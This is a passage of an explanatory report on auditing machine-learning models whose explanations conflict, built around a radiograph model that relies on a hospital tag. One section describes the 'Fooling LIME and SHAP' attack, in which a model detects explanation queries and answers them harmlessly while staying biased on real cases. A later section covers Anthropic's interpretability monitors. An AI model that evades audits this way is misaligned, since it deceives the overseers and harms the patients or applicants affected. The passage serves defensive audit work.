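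This could give little weight to the one method that has found the fault. Suppose three gradient-based methods have an agreement score of 0.9 with each other and only 0.2 with a query-based method. Each gradient-based method gets a weight of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67, and the query-based method gets 0.2. The query-based method's share of the total weight falls from 25% to 9%, even if the other three are wrong for the same reason.

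AGREE matched or beat plain averaging on seven of eight datasets for explanations of single cases, but brought no real improvement for explanations of whole models. Pirie and colleagues scored each explanation by using it to weight the features in a simple nearest-neighbour predictor and measuring how well that predicted the labels. This favours explanations that highlight informative features, whether or not the original model uses them. For example, an explanation that highlighted the hospital tag would score very well even if the model ignored the tag.

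Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead, adding a penalty during training when the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not cover. The networks lost some accuracy but still outperformed linear models. To check that the explanations had not become meaningless, they added random features to another dataset. LIME ranked at least one of these in its top five in 9.1% of cases after the new training, compared with 11.8% after ordinary training.

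Training a network so that two methods agree may be useful to someone building a new model, but it can't resolve a conflict about the model the hospital already uses. It also makes later agreement less informative, because an auditor who finds that the methods agree has mostly learned that the supplier's training worked.

### Errors that methods share

A second method adds evidence only if it could have produced a different result when the first was wrong. SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, can miss the tag if the model's output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can both miss it if their baselines contain it. In either case, two heat maps provide little more evidence than one.

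Biologists made this mistake with the mesosome, an apparent new structure in bacteria that they observed in the 1950s and 1960s with both light and electron microscopes and after several kinds of preparation. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains that these observations still relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists now consider mesosomes an artefact.

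One way to measure such overlap is to calculate how many independent methods a set is worth. *EviDial* (2026) does this for five language-model judges that annotated 587 transcripts, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the judges. The ratio is 5 if the judges are uncorrelated and 1 if they always agree. It came to 1.40, the value for five judges if every pair had a correlation of about 0.8.

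However, five perfect judges would also have a ratio of 1, because they would all give the correct answer. To find out whether attribution methods share errors, an auditor should therefore calculate the correlations separately for models known to rely on the tag and models known not to.

Counting the runs that two checks both flag can also reveal overlap between the checks. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares four kinds of check on runs of AI agents. An alarm trained on outcomes and a pass-or-fail check had 161 flagged runs in common, compared with the 93 expected if the two checks were unrelated. The alarm and a rule checker had 131 in common, close to the expected 136. The paper concludes that verdicts should not simply be added up.

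*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends removing one shared dependency and measuring how much of the conclusion still holds. If three heat maps of a tagged radiograph all fail to highlight the tag, the auditor could rerun them with an untagged baseline. If all three then highlight it, their earlier agreement came from the baseline.

### Methods that fail for different reasons

Triangulation means using methods with different weaknesses to answer the same question. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out criteria for doing this in research on the causes of disease. Under these criteria, researchers compare at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated, make sure the approaches address the same causal question, and state each one's biases and, where possible, their direction. Agreement is most convincing when the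 biases would push the results in opposite directions.

The radiograph audit can meet this last condition. The concept test tends to produce false alarms when its concept direction mixes the tag with young bones. Erasing the tag from young children's radiographs tends to miss the fault, because the bones alone may keep the answer the same. If the concept test is positive and erasing the tag also changes many answers, neither weakness explains both results.

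Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical analyses of the same data as triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unmeasured causes can bias them all. By this standard, applying five attribution methods to the same radiographs with the same baseline tests how much the choice of method matters, but it doesn't provide five separate pieces of evidence.

Whether two methods are independent also depends on the question. *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) gives the example of two types of brain scan, one tracking blood oxygen and the other electrical currents. They are fairly independent evidence of which brain area is active, but not of what the person is thinking, because both rely on the same assumptions about what each area does. In the radiograph audit, a heat map and a concept test may be fairly independent evidence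 that something about the tagged images matters. But if both use only the hospital's own tagged images, they share a weakness as evidence of which feature matters, the letters or the contrast of that hospital's machine.

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) objects that triangulation helps least when people need it most, because different methods usually disagree and there is no systematic way to combine conflicting results. Stegenga's example is the spread of influenza, where clinical experience suggested close contact while mathematical models and some experiments suggested transmission through the air. More kinds of evidence had not settled the question. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) notes that the main triangulation frameworks still don't specify how to combine results into a number.

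Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that conflicting evidence can be weighed the same way as agreeing evidence, as long as researchers have grounds for judging how reliable each method is. If they have none, they should suspend judgement. In *Triangulation in biomedical research*, Wolters (2025) adds that disagreement can draw attention to a bias or a real difference between populations.

This reply works better for audits than for many areas of science. An auditor with enough access can train models with a known fault and test every method on them, whereas an epidemiologist can't create a population in which the cause of a disease is known. Stegenga's objection still applies when nobody has run such tests, or when the real fault is unlike the planted ones.

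### The radiograph case in numbers

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the model has the suspected fault, divided by its probability if the model does not. A ratio above 1 supports the suspicion, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The numbers in this example are invented. Before any tests, the auditor thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the model relies on the tag.

| Finding | Probability if the model relies on the tag | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
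|---|---|---|---|
| The heat map marks the tag | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The concept test is positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Tagged training images gain no influence | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that the model relies on the tag divided by the probability that it doesn't. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the findings are independent, the auditor multiplies these by each ratio:

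$$0.25 \times 2 \times 7 \times 0.44 \approx 1.56 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.56}{1 + 1.56} \approx 0.61$$

The probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.61. It would have been 0.50 if only the concept test had been negative, and 0.78 if only the heat map had been negative. A simple vote would have been two to one in all three cases.

Stegenga and Menon stress that multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent both among models with the fault and among models without it. Independence among the models without the fault matters a lot here. If the heat map and concept test are independent, both raise a false alarm on 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of sound models, and both are positive for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of faulty ones, so their combined ratio is 56/4 = 14. If the false alarms coincide on 7% of sound models instead, the combined ratio is only 56/7 = 8, and the final probability falls from 0.61 to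 0.47.

If every false alarm from the concept test came with a false alarm from the heat map, the pair would be worth 56/10 = 5.6, less than the concept test alone. Two findings can even support a claim separately but count against it together. In Stegenga and Menon's example, half the suspects in a murder come from the town of La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each more common among them than among the other suspects (60% against 40%). But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so a murderer with both is more likely to come from elsewhere. Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such cases are common.

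Next, the auditor adds the tag to teenagers' radiographs and compares the effect with that of a control patch. Suppose the tag moves many more answers to "pre-puberty" than the patch does in 90% of models that rely on the tag and in 3% of models that don't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.03 = 30, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.1/0.97 ≈ 0.10.

| | Before the intervention | After a positive result | After a negative result |
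|---|---|---|---|
| The three findings are independent | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The first two together are worth 8 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The intervention changes the probability much more than the other findings did. It also makes the question of dependence less important, since the probabilities under the two assumptions now differ by 2 to 6 percentage points instead of 14. A positive intervention result alone would have raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.88.

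A positive intervention also makes the starting probability matter less. If the auditor had started from 0.05 or 0.5 instead of 0.2, the three independent findings would have raised the probability to 0.25 or 0.86. A positive intervention would then have raised it to 0.91 or 0.99.

The auditor should not count the same measurement twice. If the heat map's baseline was the same radiograph without the tag, the intervention would repeat the heat map's comparison and add almost no new evidence.

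### Where the error rates come from

No published table gives these rates for a hospital's own model, so someone has to estimate them. With the supplier's data and code, the auditor could do this in four steps:

1. Train 20 copies of the model on data where the tag marks pre-puberty, and 20 on data where it appears equally often in every age group.
2. Use Adebayo and colleagues' score to confirm which copies rely on the tag.
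3. Have someone who doesn't know which copies are faulty run each method, with the settings and the definition of a positive result fixed in advance.
4. Count how often each method is positive for faulty and for sound copies, and how often the methods are wrong together.

Even forty trained copies give only rough estimates. Suppose the concept test is positive for 14 of the 20 faulty copies and 2 of the 20 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 7, as in the example, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 27. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of 0.61 could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.86. Joint errors are even harder to estimate. Reliably distinguishing a 4% rate of shared false alarms from a 7% rate would take about 400 sound copies.

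Randomised copies take less compute because they need no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several other comparisons, such as resetting only one block of the network or using a checkpoint from early in training. These comparisons measure how often a method finds something when there is nothing to find, but not how often it detects a real fault. They may also underestimate false alarms, since a network with random parameters has not learned about young bones and so can't confuse them with the tag as a trained network can.

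Even well-measured rates may not apply to the deployed model. The copies start from different random parameters, and the planted fault may be stronger or simpler than the real one. If the auditor plants the fault by fine-tuning the deployed model, the extra training may change how well the methods work, as Wang and colleagues found with language models. Rates also differ between faults. Adebayo and colleagues' tests detected the tag much better than blur, so an auditor can't use rates for tags to judge whether the model relies on blur.

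The column for models that don't rely on the tag has a less obvious problem. The "sound" copies have no planted fault, but the deployed model could rely on the hospital's contrast instead of the tag. A concept test built from the hospital's own images might then be positive 60% of the time rather than 10%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 7 to 1.2. The auditor should therefore include some copies with the most plausible alternative faults and calculate the answer separately for each.

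Reliance on the tag is also a matter of degree. Most of the copies would score near the extremes on Adebayo and colleagues' measure, but a deployed model could well score 0.4. Rates from the two extremes are weak evidence of how methods behave in between. Partial reliance could still harm patients.

### When to leave the numbers out

A calculated probability is useful if the error rates come from enough similar models, someone has checked for shared errors, and the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. The auditor should report the range, not just a single figure such as 0.61. Without measured rates, the auditor can still use the calculation privately to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. For example, raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.9 requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 36. The heat map and concept test together multiply them by 14 at most, so the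 auditor needs stronger evidence.

In many audits, the rates would be guesses, and reporting them to two decimal places would hide that. A written argument that ranks the evidence is then more honest. In it, the auditor should state what else could have produced each result. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, recommend identifying the main weakness of each study and looking for evidence that doesn't share it. They also recommend positive controls, which are known effects that any reliable method should detect. For example, covering the whole hand should greatly change the radiograph model's output, so a method that gives the hand no importance deserves little weight.

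For the radiograph model, a reasonable ranking would be:

1. Changes to the tag in the deployed model's inputs, with controls, because they test the suspected dependence directly.
2. Retraining with the tags erased, which tests where the dependence came from but uses new models.
3. Agreement between a heat map and a concept test that use different images and have different weaknesses.
4. Several heat maps that share gradients or a baseline, counted as one result.
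5. Prototypes or descriptions that merely look plausible.

The order can change depending on how well each test was done. An edit that leaves a visible rectangle may be weaker evidence than a carefully controlled concept test. The auditor should explain any change to the order.

A written argument can hide bias as easily as a calculation can. Wolters warns that researchers may report only the results that agree, and suggests involving separate investigators. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing every method they ran, including those that found nothing, and by having a colleague rank the evidence before seeing the auditor's conclusion. If the two rankings lead to different conclusions, the report should include both and identify the result they disagree about.

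## What sign-off requires and what to do when a conflict remains

When the evidence still conflicts, someone has to decide whether the hospital can keep using the model, with little guidance from the law.

### What the law and supervisors require

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it or create risks, and, "where applicable", the system's technical means of providing information that helps explain its output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system can interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and can override it.

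*Article 86*, in the Commission's text, applies when someone believes that a decision based on a listed high-risk system has significantly harmed them. It gives them the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 in July 2026. Article 86 kept the Act's general starting date, given in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu. The dates depend on the kind of system:

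| | Radiograph model, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Model that scores people for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Does not apply | Since 2 August 2026 |

The table overstates the protection for models already in use. If a supplier put a high-risk system on the market before Articles 13 and 14 start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, this exemption means Article 86 applies to very little before December 2027.

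US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. But the guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

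In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that the labelling of AI-enabled medical devices explain any visualisations that add context to the output, describe known limitations, and report performance by patient group, site and data-collection equipment. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was a priority for the coming fiscal year.

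The three EU articles, the bank guidance and the FDA's labelling recommendations prescribe neither an explanation method nor a rule for conflicting explanations. A supplier could therefore provide heat maps, describe them properly, and still leave the auditor with no legal rule for deciding whether the map or the concept test is right. The duties to disclose limitations are more useful. Once an audit has shown that a hospital tag can change the predicted age group, the tag is a known circumstance that affects accuracy, and Article 13 would require the instructions to mention it.

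### Explanations from someone with a stake in the result

Suppliers usually want their models approved. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a supplier could exploit the unrealistic inputs that these methods create. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and built a model with two parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered} \end{cases}$$

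Here *f* is a biased classifier that classifies real cases, and ψ is a harmless-looking one that handles the explanation method's queries. In one test, *f* classified criminal defendants by race alone, while ψ used a feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the unrelated feature first. The attack worked less consistently on SHAP.

A supplier could hide the radiograph model's reliance on the tag by having it detect LIME's grey patches and base its output for those images on the bones alone. The model would still use the tag on real radiographs. A tag pasted neatly onto a genuine radiograph is much harder to detect than a hand with half of it greyed out, which is another reason to prefer careful edits. The auditor should also mix edited radiographs with ordinary ones, keep the supplier from knowing which are which, and confirm that the tested model is the one the hospital runs.

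Suppliers can mislead without tampering with the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant, for example, can choose among many methods, baselines and settings, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with. With the radiograph model, a supplier could make the tag look unimportant just by choosing a baseline that contains it.

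Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an outside examiner would solve the problem. The examiner needs access to the model to check an explanation, and could use that access to investigate the model's behaviour directly. This is a strong reason not to accept a supplier's explanations as evidence. It is a weaker reason to reject explanations the auditor produces, because a heat map or a list of influential images can suggest a test the auditor would not have thought of.

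### How much an honest explanation can save

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries explanations can save an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's postcode. The auditor sends inputs to the supplier, who returns the model's answer and an explanation for each.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode. If changing the postcode alters the answer in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. With explanations, the number of queries depends on the model and the method:

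| Model and explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, with the closest input that gets the opposite answer | 1 |
| Linear classifier, with a surrounding region where the answer stays the same | About as many as without explanations |
| Decision tree, with the path that led to the answer | Proportional to the number of nodes in the tree |

One query is enough in the first row because the difference between an input and the closest input with the opposite answer is parallel to the classifier's weights. Suppose the closest approved application to a rejected one has an income 4 units higher, a debt 2 units lower and the same postcode value. The weights are then in the ratio 4 to −2 to 0, so the model ignores the postcode. In experiments, Yadav and colleagues found that the other two kinds of explanation also saved many queries in typical cases.

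These savings depend on the supplier telling the truth. A dishonest supplier could return a false "closest" application with an unchanged postcode, and the auditor would stop after one query with the wrong answer. The one-query result also doesn't apply to deep networks, where the most important features can differ from one image to the next. An auditor can use a supplier's explanations to decide which pairs to test first, but should still test them.

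### Rudin's case for replacing the model

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argued that people should avoid this situation by using interpretable models. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which ones.

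Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of the proposal would require suppliers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

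London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, takes the opposite view and argues that demonstrated accuracy matters more than an explanation, since doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. That is reasonable where the tests would expose a serious fault, but the radiograph model can pass an accuracy test because of its fault.

Others question what interpretability achieves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. The prototype networks described earlier support their argument. ProtoPNet came partly from Rudin's own research group, and Baniecki and Biecek later showed that such networks can display misleading prototypes. Even a truly simple model may not help people catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring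 Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a small linear model were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

Rudin's proposal is most convincing for credit. An auditor can ask the lender to train an interpretable model on the same data and, if it is about as accurate, to explain why the black box is still necessary. Radiographs would first have to be converted into columns of data, for example by outlining and measuring each bone. A model that used only those measurements could not use a tag in the corner of the image, though the measuring software would need its own tests.

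### Four possible decisions

The auditor can recommend one of four decisions, depending on how much harm the suspected fault could do and what the remaining conflict is about.

| Decision | Conflict that remains | Harm at stake | Radiograph example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Different specifications explain it, and interventions show no effect that matters | Any level, if the tests covered the patients at risk | One heat map used a tagged baseline, and adding or erasing tags changes almost no answers |
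| Approve for limited use, with monitoring | The doubt concerns cases the hospital can recognise | Someone can catch an error before it affects treatment | The model passed on images from two machines, but results for a third conflict |
| Require a repair and a new test | The fault is established, but methods disagree about its cause | Serious, but the hospital can manage without the model meanwhile | Tags move teenagers to pre-puberty, and it is unclear whether contrast also contributes |
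| Refuse | A serious fault is plausible, and nobody can test for it or repair it | Severe or hard to reverse | The supplier forbids edited images and will not run the tests itself |

A simple calculation shows why harm matters as much as the strength of the evidence. Suppose that using a sound model is worth 1 unit to patients, while using a faulty one costs them 9. If *p* is the probability of the fault, using the model is worthwhile on average only when

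$$(1-p)\times 1 > p \times 9, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 0.1$$

In the invented case from the previous section, the probability after a negative intervention result was 0.14 or 0.08, depending on whether two methods shared their false alarms. The hospital should stop using the model at 0.14 and continue at 0.08, so its decision depends on a technical question that the auditor may be unable to answer.

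Limiting the model's use can make that question less important. Suppose a radiologist estimates each child's bone age before seeing the model's answer. This takes time, so the benefit of a sound model falls to 0.5, but the harm from a faulty one falls to 2. The threshold rises to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and limited use is acceptable at either probability. The radiologist must estimate first because someone who has already seen "pre-puberty" may be inclined to agree.

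Monitoring must be able to detect the suspected fault. If the hospital takes 2,000 radiographs a year and the tag contradicts the bones in 1% of them, only 20 cases a year are informative. A model that gets half of these wrong loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy, which is easy to miss. The hospital should therefore record whether each image has a tag and track the conflicting cases separately. It could also run a fixed set of edited radiographs through the model every month.

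Covering the tag on incoming images would stop the model from placing tagged teenagers in pre-puberty, but if the model needs the tag to recognise pre-puberty, it would then misclassify young children. A repaired model has to pass the tests with and without tags, and the auditor should add tests for contrast and blur in case retraining has replaced the tag with another shortcut.

Some conflicts remain because the supplier has withheld access. An auditor who treats such a conflict as neutral rewards the supplier for withholding it. If the missing test was feasible and the possible harm is serious, the doubt should count against the supplier, and the auditor should either limit the approved uses or refuse sign-off. The Federal Reserve's guidance takes a milder approach to banks that use a model before validating it, suggesting that they limit its use or monitor it more closely.

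### How an AI developer treats such evidence

Anthropic uses interpretability tools on its own language models, but gives them a supporting role. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

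This fits the test results for such tools, which can provide good leads but often fail to identify causes. An auditor can apply the same policy to any model by investigating when a monitor flags that the model is hiding something, and running the other tests even when it flags nothing. Anthropic is an interested party when it describes its own tools, although a developer has little incentive to understate how well its tools work.

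### What the record should contain

A good record lets another auditor repeat the work and reach their own conclusion. For the radiograph model, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Identifier and checksum of the deployed file, and the image-processing settings |
| Access | Parameters and activations, but no training data; the supplier declined a request for it on 3 March |
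| Specifications | Output explained, baseline, treatment of missing features, layer, concept images and random seeds for each method |
| Who produced each result | Heat maps by the auditor; influence scores by the supplier |
| Results | All of them, including the concept test that found no effect of the tag |
| Interventions | Predictions written beforehand, edited images, controls, and effects by age group |
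| Remaining doubt | The tag and the hospital's contrast were not separated for children under five |
| Decision and conditions | Limited use for six months, with a radiologist's estimate first |
| Reasons to reopen the audit | Retraining, a new X-ray machine, or more than two errors on the monthly test set |

The entry for remaining doubt should specify which patients the doubt concerns, so that a radiologist knows which answers to double-check. "Some uncertainty remains about explainability" is too vague for this.

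### Why a retrained model needs a new audit

An updated model may need a new audit even when the supplier objects that it gives the same answers as the old one, because models that make identical predictions can have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 tabular datasets. When two models made identical predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. The disagreement was mostly between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models.

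A small example shows how this happens. A lender approves applicants only if they have both a sufficient income (*x*₁ = 1) and a clean credit history (*x*₂ = 1). One model adds the two features and approves if the sum exceeds 1.5. Another multiplies them and approves if the product exceeds 0.5. They agree on every applicant. Assume that each feature is 1 for half of all applicants, independently of the other. For someone with a sufficient income but a poor credit history, the Shapley values are:

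| Model | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Product | +0.125 | −0.375 |

Each explanation is faithful to its own model's score. In the model that adds the two features, each feature has the same effect whatever the other's value, while in the model that multiplies them, income has no effect without a clean history. If the lender replaced one model with the other, the old explanations would no longer be correct, even though no applicant's result would change.

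The study is weaker evidence about retraining a model of the same type. Tree models trained on the same data had almost identical attributions. But Thackshanaramana cites earlier work in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores varied when researchers retrained the same kind of network from different random starts. New data can change a model more than a new random start can. If the hospital adds a year of radiographs from a second site with its own tag, the new model could learn a shortcut that did not exist at the previous audit and still score just as well on the old test images.

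Suppliers of medical devices may be able to retrain a model without returning to the regulator if the change was authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer specifies such changes for authorisation. An auditor can ask for the plan to include the intervention tests, with limits the new version has to meet.

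The new audit can take less work than the first. The auditor already has the edited radiographs and can run them through the new model on the same day. If the effects of the tag, contrast and blur are all still within the limits, and the supplier has not changed the type of model or its data sources, a shorter review of typical cases and errors may be enough. Otherwise, the auditor should repeat the full sequence. The earlier concept directions and influence scores describe the old model's activations and training, so the auditor has to recompute them before using them as evidence about the new model.
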